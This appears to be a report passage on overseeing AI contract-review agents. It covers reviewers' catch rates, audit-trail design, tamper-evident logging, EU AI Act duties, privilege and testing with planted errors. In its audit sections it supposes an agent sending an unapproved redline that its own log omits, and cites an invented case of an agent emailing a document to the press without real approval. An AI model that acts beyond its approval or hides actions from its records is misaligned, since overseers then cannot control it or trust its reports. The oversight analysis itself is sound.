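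A University of Minnesota study found something similar. About 100 law students wrote a memo without AI, then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a blog post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, reports that in many cases the revision made the memo slightly worse. The risk was greatest for the best students. The study recommends not using AI under tight deadlines or when tired. A contract team could also ask lawyers to record why they dropped a concern after reading the agent's note.

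Some evidence also supports reading the source first. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it. Students with the summary couldn't answer the questions correctly or fully, because the summary had lost the nuances of the case. Worledge and colleagues also mention an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting in the original document cut time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A team could therefore have the agent highlight passages in the contract instead of summarising it. The agent won't highlight a clause it has missed, though, so the lawyer also needs a fixed list of terms to look for.

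Reading the liability terms first might take five minutes per contract, or about 83 hours a month for 1,000 contracts. That would use up much of the time the agent saves, so it makes sense only for terms where missing a mistake would be expensive.

Another suggestion is to rotate reviewers, so that nobody works with the same agent long enough to stop checking. The mammogram results make this plausible, because trust built on early successes seemed to persist through later mistakes. But the case for rotation seems to rest on this kind of reasoning rather than on experiments with lawyers. Rotation also brings in reviewers who know less about the supplier and the deal.

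Telling lawyers to be careful isn't a reliable remedy. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations.

Having a second AI model check the work doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI judges on clinical notes, and the standard designs could barely distinguish notes with omissions from complete ones. A version that first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note did better, but it still flagged only 20.6% of notes with omissions, along with 2.1% of complete notes.

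### What a 60% catch rate lets through

Suppose a company handles 1,000 contracts a month, and its agent misses a critical term in 30 of them (3%). If reviewers catch 60% of those misses, they correct 18 contracts, and the company signs the other 12 with the problem still in them. That adds up to 144 contracts a year.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Misses corrected per month | Misses that get through | Share of all contracts |
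|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 21 | 2.1% |
| 60% | 18 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 24 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 0.3% |

The 30% row is close to what the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation achieved.

A better agent doesn't necessarily fix this. If the vendor halves the miss rate to 1.5%, the agent will miss 15 a month, and reviewers who catch 60% of those would let only six through. But reviewers who see fewer mistakes may check less. If their catch rate dropped to 20%, 12 contracts would get through, the same as before.

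A second reviewer may also help less than expected, because an exception that one lawyer overlooks is probably hard for the other to find too, especially if both start from the same note. Even if two lawyers each caught 60% of misses independently, together they would catch 84%, and about five contracts a month would still get through.

### How a team can measure its own catch rate

A team can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by putting known mistakes into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. The mistake has to be in what the agent tells the reviewer. For example, the team could pair a contract that has an exception in clause 11.4 with an agent's note that omits it. The agent's own past mistakes are the most realistic test cases, if the team has kept them.

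Reviewers should know that the team plants mistakes in some contracts, but not which ones. Someone outside the review has to keep the list of test contracts and stop each one before it reaches a supplier. The team should count a catch only if the reviewer corrects the planted mistake, because she might edit something else and miss it. The team should also count how often she wrongly changes the agent's correct decisions, because a reviewer who objects to everything would have a perfect catch rate.

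Small samples give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted misses, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. For the company with 30 real misses a month, that means between about 8 and 16 get through. If the team plants ten a month, it will need five months to reach 50. It could finish sooner by planting more at once, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

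A team can give some of the same contracts to lawyers without the agent's note. If they catch 85% of the planted problems and lawyers with the note catch 60%, the note is probably distracting lawyers from the contract, and reading the contract first could help. If both groups catch 60%, the problems are hard to find, and the team needs a better checklist or more time per contract. The team should keep results for omissions and visible errors separate, because a high score on misquoted clauses could hide a low score on missing exceptions.

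Many legal teams' software already records how quickly reviewers approve contracts and what share of the agent's decisions they change (the override rate). These figures are useful as warning signs. For example, a lawyer who approves a 60-page contract in 40 seconds hasn't read it. But a slow reviewer can also miss a mistake, and faster review isn't necessarily less accurate. The students in Worledge and colleagues' study were both faster and more accurate with AI.

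The override rate is just as ambiguous. If the agent misses a term in 3% of contracts and the reviewer catches 60% of those misses, she overrides it in 1.8% of contracts. The rate would be the same if the agent missed a term in only 1.8% of contracts and she caught every miss. Williams makes the same point about acceptance rates, which may be high because the tool is reliable or because the reviewer is lenient. A sudden drop in overrides doesn't show whether the agent is missing fewer terms or the reviewer is catching fewer of its misses, but it is a good reason to run a test with planted errors.

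### How do lawyers do without an agent?

Lawyers working alone also miss terms, so twelve missed terms a month may not be as bad as it sounds. LawNext (2025) reports on a study of 30 contract drafting tasks in which the best human lawyer produced reliable work 70% of the time and the best AI tool 73.3%. The study tested drafting rather than review, but it also found that AI tools identified legal risks the lawyers had missed.

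Courts make similar mistakes under time pressure. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted and found that the court should have refused 4% of them because of serious defects and awarded less in another 10%. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, and the average file is 55 pages long.

A fair test therefore compares the whole process with the agent to the whole process without it. In the example, the agent and its reviewers together miss a critical term in 1.2% of contracts. If the company's lawyers used to miss one in 2% of contracts, the new process is an improvement, with 12 bad contracts a month instead of 20. If they used to miss one in only 0.5% of contracts, the new process is much worse. Most companies don't know their old rate, so they would have to measure it by having lawyers review contracts with planted problems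 without the agent's help. They also need to compare the severity of the misses, since one uncapped liability clause can cost more than a dozen wrong notice periods.

A team should also check how much review improves the agent's work. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, students using AI were one to three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, a small gain for the time they spent. On the seventh, whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the AI alone was right 93% of the time and students using it 91%. Such small differences could be due to chance, but a team that finds the same pattern in its own larger tests can move its lawyers' time to the clauses where they catch the most mistakes.

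## What must a record contain for a decision to be audited?

Reviewers miss some of an agent's mistakes, so sooner or later a company will have to find out how a bad clause got into a signed contract. Suppose one of the buyer's employees leaks the software supplier's confidential pricing in 2028, and the supplier claims $3 million. The contract caps liability at 36 months' fees, or $600,000, but clause 11.4 removes the cap for breaches of confidentiality. The general counsel wants to know whether the agent missed that clause, whether a lawyer approved it, and whether other contracts have the same problem. By then the people who handled the deal may have left, and the vendor will probably have replaced the agent's model, so she has to rely on the audit trail.

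### From questions to fields

An auditor, a court and the supplier would ask much the same questions, and the questions determine what the record must hold.

| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | The exact contract draft, the agent's instructions, every document it retrieved, and any document it looked for and didn't find |
| Which rule applied? | The text and version of the playbook and the authority table on that day |
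| What made the decision? | The versions of the agent and its underlying model, and their settings |
| What did it change? | Every tool action with its details, the output, and each clause before and after |
| Who approved? | The escalation note, the approver's account, the exact draft she approved and any conditions |
| What happened next? | Later edits, who made them, and the signed version |
| Could anyone have altered the record? | Who wrote each part, who can change it, and what proof someone outside the team holds |

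The record must also include the time of each event, because the order of events often determines who was responsible. It must contain a copy of the playbook as it stood on the day of the decision, since a link to "the current playbook" will open a different version once the playbook is revised.

Logs often lack detail about actions. An entry that reads "email sent" doesn't show which redline went to which supplier. Zhao (2026) finds this gap in a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient.

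Logs can also omit who was responsible for doing or checking each task. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual fields (inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors) aren't enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion over these responsibilities. For a contract agent, the authority table and the approver's conditions supply much of the missing information.

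### One complete entry

The example below records the decision on the 36-month cap. It uses digests, also called hashes, which are short strings of characters that software computes from a file. Changing even one comma changes the digest, so two people can compare digests to confirm they have the same draft. Real digests are much longer than these abbreviated ones.

| Field | Entry | Who wrote it |
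|---|---|---|
| Decision | Liability cap, software services agreement, $200,000 a year | Agent's software |
| Contract | Supplier's second draft, received 3 November 2026, 09:12, digest 9f2c…e1 | Document system |
| Other documents | Order form, digest 41ab…07. Security schedule: not found | Document system |
| Rules | Playbook version 7: at most 24 months' fees ($400,000), no exceptions. Authority table version 3: anything beyond that goes to the general counsel | Document system |
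| Instructions | "Bring this draft within the playbook and escalate anything outside your authority", plus standing instructions, digest d310…4f | Agent's software |
| Agent and model | Agent 4.2, model version of 15 September 2026, default settings | Agent's software |
| Actions, 3 November | 14:02 opened the draft. 14:03 opened the playbook. 14:04 searched the draft for "liability" and "confidential". 14:06 read clauses 11.2 and 11.4. 14:07 searched for the security schedule | Agent's software |
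| Output | Cap of 36 months' fees ($600,000) in clause 11.2. Clause 11.4 removes it for breaches of confidentiality | Agent's software |
| Stated reason | "36 months exceeds the limit, and the playbook allows no exceptions to the cap" | Agent's software |
| Escalation | 14:09 sent a note to the general counsel, quoting both clauses | Approval system |
| Approval | 4 November, 10:15: the general counsel approved redline c7d0…52, which keeps 36 months, deletes clause 11.4 and asks for the security schedule | Approval system |
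| Sending | 10:21 delivered redline c7d0…52 to the supplier's lawyer | Mail system |
| Later edits | 9 November, 16:40: a contracts lawyer restored clause 11.4. New digest 08be…9a. No new approval | Document and approval systems |
| Signature | 12 November, 11:05: the head of procurement signed version 08be…9a | Signature system |
| Checkpoint | 12 November, 23:59: latest log digest, 5ad3…c8 | Outside auditor |

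In practice, the software would store each event separately as it happened, linked by contract number. The general counsel can now answer her first question. The agent found clause 11.4 and escalated it correctly. She approved a draft without the clause, but a lawyer put it back five days later and nobody asked for her approval again. She can look for similar cases in contracts that someone edited between approval and signature.

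If the record contained only "general counsel approved, 4 November", without the digests, it would look as if she had accepted the uncapped liability.

Zhao illustrates the same danger with an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent emails a document to a press address, and the only sign of approval is a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The separate system that issues approvals has none for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that someone using an employee's account clicked a button. Contract approvals should likewise go through a system the agent doesn't control, and each should name the exact draft. Even then, the record can't show whether the approver understood what she was approving.

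### What a stored reason is evidence of

The "stated reason" in the example is evidence only that the agent wrote those words at 14:09, because the explanation may not describe what actually caused the decision. The rows on what the agent opened and searched are better evidence, and the rows that other systems wrote are better still.

Readers of a record easily lose track of who wrote each part. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave records of coding agents' runs to three AI models and asked them what had happened and how well the evidence supported their answers. The models named the fault the agent had worked on in 74–91% of runs, so the records were useful. But they also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence was corroborated, meaning that it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A legal team that uses AI to summarise audit trails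 should expect the same problem, and a column like "Who wrote it" lets a person check.

### Is the log unaltered?

The term "audit trail" can cover three separate claims by a vendor: that nobody has altered the log, that the log is complete, and that someone could repeat the decision. Legartis' *AI for Contract Review*, for instance, lists a "Complete audit trail" as a selling point. A buyer should ask for separate evidence for each claim, because one can be true of a product even if the others are false.

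Hash chaining is the usual way to show that a log is unaltered. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses to record agents' permissions, the software computes each digest from three things:

digest of entry n = SHA-256(digest of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

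SHA-256 is a standard formula for computing a digest, a short code derived from an entry's contents. Each entry also stores the digest of the entry before it. Suppose entry 12 records an approval of 36 months, and someone later changes it to 60. The contents of entry 12 no longer match its digest. If they replace that digest too, it no longer matches the copy in entry 13. Deleting entry 12 also causes a mismatch, because entry 13 still holds the deleted entry's digest. Anyone can detect the change by recomputing the digests from the start and finding the first mismatch.

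But someone who controls the whole log can change entry 12 and recompute every later digest so that the new chain passes the check. The company can guard against this by regularly giving the latest digest to someone outside, such as its auditor or a time-stamping service. A rewritten chain would end in a different digest from the one the auditor holds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log held by its operator may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. If the vendor runs the log, the buyer can hold these digests itself, though a supplier suing the buyer may prefer that a neutral party hold them.

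### Is the log complete?

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it, or that the software left an entry out. Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made the surrounding software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

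Logs can also lose entries without anyone meaning to deceive. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records and found that 33 (9%) would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing in those 33 records showed that they were incomplete.

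Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to a copy of each of 115 records. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. People judging in groups of three flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Another AI reader flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second record, outside the agent's software, of what passed between the model and that software. They checked the agent's log against this ledger for missing entries and for entries that the ledger didn't contain, which they treated as suspect. In one test with rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

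A review of 16 agent frameworks found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The review didn't cover commercial contract products, some of which may do better, but its findings are a good reason to ask any vendor which records are written by a system other than the agent. Some developers are open about the limits of their logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, describes a tamper-evident log and explicitly says that completeness is not a goal.

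A legal team's mail, document and signature systems already keep their own logs, which the team can compare with the agent's. Once a month, for example, someone could check that the redlines in the mail system's log match those in the agent's log. This works only if everything the agent sends passes through the company's mail system. If the product emails suppliers from the vendor's servers, the company has no independent record of what was sent and should change the setup before it lets the agent send anything on its own.

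Zhao proves that an independent record is necessary by comparing two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sends only approved redlines. In the other, it also sends an unapproved redline that its log leaves out. If no other system recorded the extra redline, both histories leave identical records. Any check of those records must give the same result for both, so it can't establish that every redline was approved.

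### Checking a claim about many contracts

Answering the general counsel's last question, about other contracts, means checking many decisions at once. Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The claim "Our lawyers approve unusual liability caps" leaves out all four. A checkable version is "In November 2026, under version 3 of the authority table, the general counsel approved the exact draft of every redline accepting a cap above 24 months before the agent sent it." The mail system would log what the agent sent, and the approval system would log what the general counsel approved.

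One unapproved redline disproves the claim that the agent sent only approved redlines, provided the approval log for the period is complete. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the team has to match every redline the agent sent to an approval. If the company has lost a week of approval logs, the team can't tell whether that week's redlines were approved. The audit should report the lost logs as a separate failure, but it shouldn't report the redlines as violations, because they may have been approved.

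Zhao proposes this method but reports no test of it on real records. The proof also assumes that the independent systems record everything accurately. But the method takes little effort to try, and a company that can't fill in the four elements learns that its claim was too vague to check.

### Can anyone repeat the decision?

An agent given the same contract twice may reach different decisions. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs can end in different verdicts. Turning the randomness off helps, but rounding in the provider's calculations can still vary with how many requests its computers are handling. The provider may also have updated the model without changing its name, and a search may return documents that didn't exist when the agent first decided. A vendor that promises repeatable decisions should explain how it controls all of these.

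An auditor can learn most of what she needs without running the agent again. If the record includes the draft and the playbook, a lawyer can compare clause 11.2 with the 24-month limit and judge whether the decision was right. If the software stored every model response and tool result, it can also replay the run by feeding the stored responses back in order. A replay shows whether the recorded steps are consistent with each other, but not whether the model would choose them again.

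Rerunning the agent is more useful for finding out whether other contracts have the same problem. Suppose the agent mistakenly accepted a 36-month cap, and the old model version is still available. The team can run the same draft 20 times. If the agent accepts the cap in 15 runs, the model or its instructions are probably at fault, and the team should search all the contracts the agent handled in that period. If it escalates in all 20, the mistake was probably rare, and checking a sample of those contracts may be enough. A provider may withdraw the old version within a year or two, so a team should run this test as soon as it learns of a serious mistake.

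### Does the EU AI Act require these records?

The EU AI Act probably doesn't require logs from AI agents that handle ordinary commercial contracts, because its logging duty covers only AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires those systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, so that companies and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19, on the same site, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on companies that use the systems. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias.

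These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 14.

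Annex I concerns products such as lifts and medical devices, so it has little to do with contract software. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields Annex III covers. Negotiating a software agreement with a supplier isn't on the Annex III list. The entry on justice covers AI that helps courts or dispute resolution bodies interpret facts and law, but not AI that helps a company's own lawyers read a contract.

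Some contract work could come within Annex III. An agent that decides on employees' terms or on ending their contracts may fall under the employment entry. An agent that assesses a consumer's creditworthiness before offering a loan agreement may fall under essential services. If a vendor claims that a buyer needs its logging features to comply with the Act, the buyer can ask which Annex III entry applies to its use of the agent. If the vendor can't name one, the buyer should judge the features on their usefulness.

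Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 wouldn't guarantee an entry like the one above. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, it states what the logs are for, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Logging standards

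Technical standards may eventually give buyers something more specific to ask for, but the main ones were unfinished in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft. A European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

The IETF draft is public but creates no legal duty. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and says that a confirmation in a user interface isn't authorisation by itself. Both requirements are worth copying into a vendor contract. A buyer should also require the record to include the recipient and the exact draft, which the IETF's minimum fields omit, and require a second record from a system the agent doesn't control. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before changing what the product logs.

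### Confidentiality and retention

A good audit trail contains sensitive information. The example entry includes the buyer's fallback position, its general counsel's decision and the supplier's draft terms, which may also be confidential. Anyone at the vendor who can read the log can see how far the buyer will go on liability. The company can limit this exposure by keeping full documents in its own document system and storing only digests in the vendor's log. A digest gives little protection to short values, because someone who knows that a field contains a number of months can compute the digest of every number from 1 to 60 and find the match.

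The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for contracts, where a dispute may begin years after signature. A reasonable period is the life of the contract plus the time in which someone could still sue over it. But data protection law limits how long companies can keep personal information, and an audit trail contains names, email addresses and sometimes personal data from the contract.

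*aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution. Its software encrypts the contents of each entry separately from the facts of the decision, such as whether the system allowed the action. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents but keeps the digests, and the chain still passes the check. The company can prove that it made a decision on 4 November, but not what clause 11.4 contained. For a contract still in force, that isn't enough to answer the general counsel's questions, so the company should erase personal details first and keep the clauses.

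### Could the other side obtain the record in a lawsuit?

In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Two protections may let a party withhold documents. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client for the purpose of legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because a party expects litigation. Courts began applying both to AI conversations in 2026, but the rulings so far concern people preparing for lawsuits, not agents negotiating contracts.

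In the best-known decision, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, the New York federal judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that privilege didn't cover about 31 documents recording a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence. Rakoff's reasons were that Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose the conversations, and the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. The defendant had also waived privilege over any legal advice he typed in. Work-product protection didn't apply either, because he had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

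Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that the decision applied ordinary privilege rules and doesn't make every use of AI a waiver, and that commentators have overstated it. Judge Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed the defendant to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional working as a lawyer's agent.

Several courts in civil cases have protected AI material as work product. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) describes *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal court in Michigan refused a demand for everything about the plaintiff's use of AI in the lawsuit. The court reasoned that a party waives this protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get it, and that using ChatGPT does neither. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* covers a similar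 decision on 4 June by a New York state judge, who distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal.

A Texas business court reached the same result a day earlier in *Tate Group v. Legacy*, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The court protected ChatGPT conversations that a non-lawyer had prepared in anticipation of litigation. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that the result depends on the wording of the Texas rule and may not carry over to federal courts. The court also ordered the company to list every document it had both produced in the case and fed into ChatGPT. So even when the content of an exchange is protected, a company may need a log that shows what it gave the AI.

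Jones Walker, a law firm, calls *Tate* the first decision to apply the doctrine in an ordinary commercial setting. The decision is encouraging for companies, but it probably won't protect a contract agent's routine log. In November 2026 the buyer was negotiating a software agreement and had no reason to expect a lawsuit, so nothing in the example was work product when the systems recorded it. If the general counsel uses AI in 2028 to investigate the supplier's claim, that work is much more likely to be protected.

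Protection for the original log would therefore depend on attorney–client privilege, which is stronger for some parts than others. The redline has no protection, because the supplier already has it. Times, versions and signatures have a weaker claim than the escalation note because they are mostly facts about a business transaction. The escalation note has the strongest claim because it asks the company's lawyer for a decision, though the supplier could argue that accepting a cap is a business decision and not legal advice. The claim is weaker still if procurement runs the agent without a lawyer's involvement.

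Using a business product that keeps customers' data confidential would avoid one of the problems in Heppner's case, and using AI under a lawyer's direction would avoid another. But National Law Review's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?* (2026) describes both points as unsettled. A cautious team would store escalation notes and legal advice separately from the rest of the log, so it can hand over the log without the advice.

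Privilege can also hurt the company that claims it. To prove that its general counsel never approved clause 11.4, the buyer has to show the court her 4 November approval. US courts generally don't let a party rely on privileged advice and withhold the rest on the same subject. The company should therefore write the approval so that it can be disclosed on its own. "Approved redline c7d0…52 only" shows the limit of her consent without revealing why she agreed to 36 months.

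Some lawyers will conclude that it's safer to keep fewer records, which makes some sense for the model's long reasoning text. That text may contain damaging speculation about the deal and is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A team could keep it for 90 days to investigate mistakes, then delete it under a written schedule, as long as the team stops deleting when it expects a dispute. Deleting drafts, approvals and sent redlines makes much less sense, because the supplier has its own copies of everything the agent sent. The buyer would mostly be removing the evidence that the general counsel had approved a different draft.

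## How should a team test an agent on its own contracts?

A legal team can measure how often an agent makes mistakes by running it on past contracts whose problems the lawyers already know. This test uses the team's own playbook and its suppliers' awkward drafts, which a vendor's demonstration leaves out. There is no settled method yet, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes consistent practices for testing AI as "only beginning to emerge". But published advice agrees on the main steps, and a legal team can carry them out with some help from its IT department.

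### Fix the task and the authority first

A test should cover one task. The buyer of the $200,000-a-year software, for example, might test whether the agent can bring suppliers' drafts into line with the playbook, and whether a lawyer has to read its redlines before they go out. The team writes down the type of contract, the value limit, the versions of the playbook and authority table, the files the agent may open, and what it may send.

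NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run any tests. It mainly covers tests of models but says its practices also apply to many tests of agents. A written scope helps later, when someone cites good results on software agreements as a reason to let the agent handle construction contracts, because it records which contracts the team tested.

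The team should also set its pass marks at this stage. *The Model is Not the Answer* (Williams, 2026), an article by the head of LegalOn's legal team, calls evaluation without a definition of success "procurement theater". LegalOn is a vendor, but the advice is sound, because a team that sees the results first can easily persuade itself that the score the agent got, say 85%, was the one it had intended to require.

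### Choose the contracts

The team sorts its contracts from the past year or two by type and risk, then picks some at random from each group. Random selection matters because lawyers who pick examples from memory tend to pick memorable ones. For software agreements, the groups could include contracts on the buyer's own template, contracts on suppliers' standard terms, amendments and poor scans.

Each test case should contain the file as it stood when the draft arrived, including the order form, earlier drafts and emails. The team also has to remove later versions from every folder the agent can search. Otherwise the agent may find the signed contract and copy the answer.

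About half the test cases should contain a problem and half should be sound. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, the benchmark of altered contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered commercial contracts, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged contained an alteration. A test without sound contracts would have missed these false alarms and given the model an excellent score.

A test with 120 cases might look like this:

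| Kind of case | Number | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Sound contracts within the agent's authority | 60 | Decide without a lawyer |
| Problems that arose naturally in past contracts | 20 | Whatever the lawyers agreed |
| Planted errors | 12 | Correct or escalate |
| Missing clauses or attachments | 8 | Report the gap and accept nothing that depends on it |
| Terms that conflict across documents | 8 | Escalate |
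| Questions the playbook doesn't answer | 6 | Escalate |
| Changes the agent should refuse | 6 | Reject, and hold the position if the supplier insists |

A test set with equal numbers of problem and sound cases has far more problems than the team's ordinary work, so the overall score doesn't predict accuracy in use. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of the problem cases and 99% of the sound ones. Its test score is 94.5%. If only one live contract in ten has a problem, the agent will be right on about 98% of live contracts but still miss one problem in ten.

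### Have two lawyers agree the answers

Two lawyers should review each case separately, without seeing the agent's work, and write down the right response and the clauses that support it. They then compare notes, and a third lawyer settles any remaining disagreements. The signed contract isn't a reliable answer key, because the lawyer who handled it may have missed something or conceded a point to close a deal the business needed that week.

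Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends rewriting a task if two experts wouldn't independently agree on whether an answer passes. A contract team should sometimes keep the task instead. If two good lawyers read the playbook and disagree about a 36-month cap, the playbook has no clear answer, and the agent should escalate.

The overall rate of agreement between reviewers can be misleadingly high when most cases have the same answer. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of how agents react to false accusations, two reviewers of the test material agreed on 93.2% of decisions. But most decisions went the same way, so they would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.64. Two lawyers will agree on nearly all the sound contracts, so the team should calculate agreement separately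 for the cases with problems.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Reviewers of *VADE* (2026), a collection of tasks based on professional sources, flagged 15 of 186 finance tasks, and human review confirmed faults in 12. In nine of the 12, the scoring required something the question hadn't asked for, such as a subtotal or a specific date. A contract team makes the same mistake if its key requires a comment to the supplier but the instruction asks only for a redline.

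An AI model can help look for such faults, but it shouldn't write the answer key. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) used answers that a model had drafted from commercial contracts. When two other models checked 20 of these answers against the sources, both found support for only 13.

### Keep the cases from the vendor and freeze the set-up

The vendor will need some contracts to configure the product, so the team can give it a practice set of perhaps 20, separate from the test cases, and use only that set to adjust the playbook and instructions. The team withholds the test cases until the configuration is final, because a vendor that has seen them can tune the agent to them without improving its work on future drafts.

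PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced by NIST in July 2026, that applies the same principle. Developers can't see the test data, so models can't be trained on it. The programme starts with models that interpret images and video in other fields, but the same reason for secrecy applies to contract tests.

When the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the test contracts have to pass through them, so it is difficult to keep the contracts completely secret. The team should get a written promise that nobody at the vendor will read the contracts or train on them. After the test, the team should still assume the vendor could have seen them and choose new contracts for any retest.

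Freezing the set-up means logging the versions of the agent, model, playbook and instructions, and keeping them all unchanged until the last run is finished. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, neither version will have been fully tested.

The team should also test the agent with the same kind of request it will use in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on a contract question fell by about 11 percentage points when they asked for that answer last in a list of 17 instead of first. The sample was small, but a team that plans to have the agent check 17 playbook entries at once shouldn't test them one at a time.

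### Planted errors

A planted error is useful because the team knows exactly where it is. CLAUSE sorts contract defects into five types, each of which can conflict with another part of the contract or with the law. In the software agreement, they could look like this:

| Type of defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The cap changes from "12 months' fees" to "a reasonable multiple of the fees" |
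| Omission | The sentence that keeps confidentiality duties in force after termination disappears |
| Misaligned terminology | The cap refers to "Charges", but the contract defines only "Fees" |
| Structural flaw | Clause 11.2 refers to exceptions in clause 14.3, which doesn't exist |
| Inconsistency | Clause 11.2 sets a cap of 12 months' fees and clause 19 sets one of 36 |

A lawyer makes a change in a copy of a sound contract, and a second lawyer confirms that it creates exactly one real problem. The team then saves the text as a new file so that the agent can't find the edit in the revision history.

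CLAUSE's results are of little use for judging current products because the four models it tested are small or old. The three people who checked a quarter of the AI-made defects were language-technology researchers, although a legal expert had approved the categories. CLAUSE warns that a strong score isn't "a deployment readiness guarantee". It also tests each type of defect in isolation, while real problems interact. A team should therefore include a few pairs of related defects, such as an undefined term in the cap and an exception that depends on the same term.

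The team can grade an agent's explanations separately for clarity and completeness, because a single mark for "quality" could reward a clear note that leaves out half the problem. In CLAUSE, AI judges gave the models' explanations about 4 for clarity but only about 2 for completeness, on a scale of 0 to 5.

### Missing clauses and conflicting documents

Missing terms can be expensive. CLAUSE cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract with no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses, such as lost profits) led to a $14.5 million liability, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

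*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) describes terms missing from clauses drafted by AI, and a team can remove the same terms from its test contracts. Termination clauses often lacked a cure period, which gives a party time to fix a breach before the other can end the contract. Insurance clauses lacked minimum cover, and jurisdiction clauses didn't name a court. An agent that tends to leave out a cure period when drafting may also miss the omission when reviewing a supplier's contract.

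For each test case with a missing clause, the team needs another in which the clause is present but hard to find, for example in a schedule. Otherwise an agent that always reports "no such clause" would do well. In *ContractEval*, the rate at which models wrongly reported that a contract had no relevant clause ranged from about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to more than 30% for one small open model. Those models date from 2025, but a product may still run a cheap model for this step.

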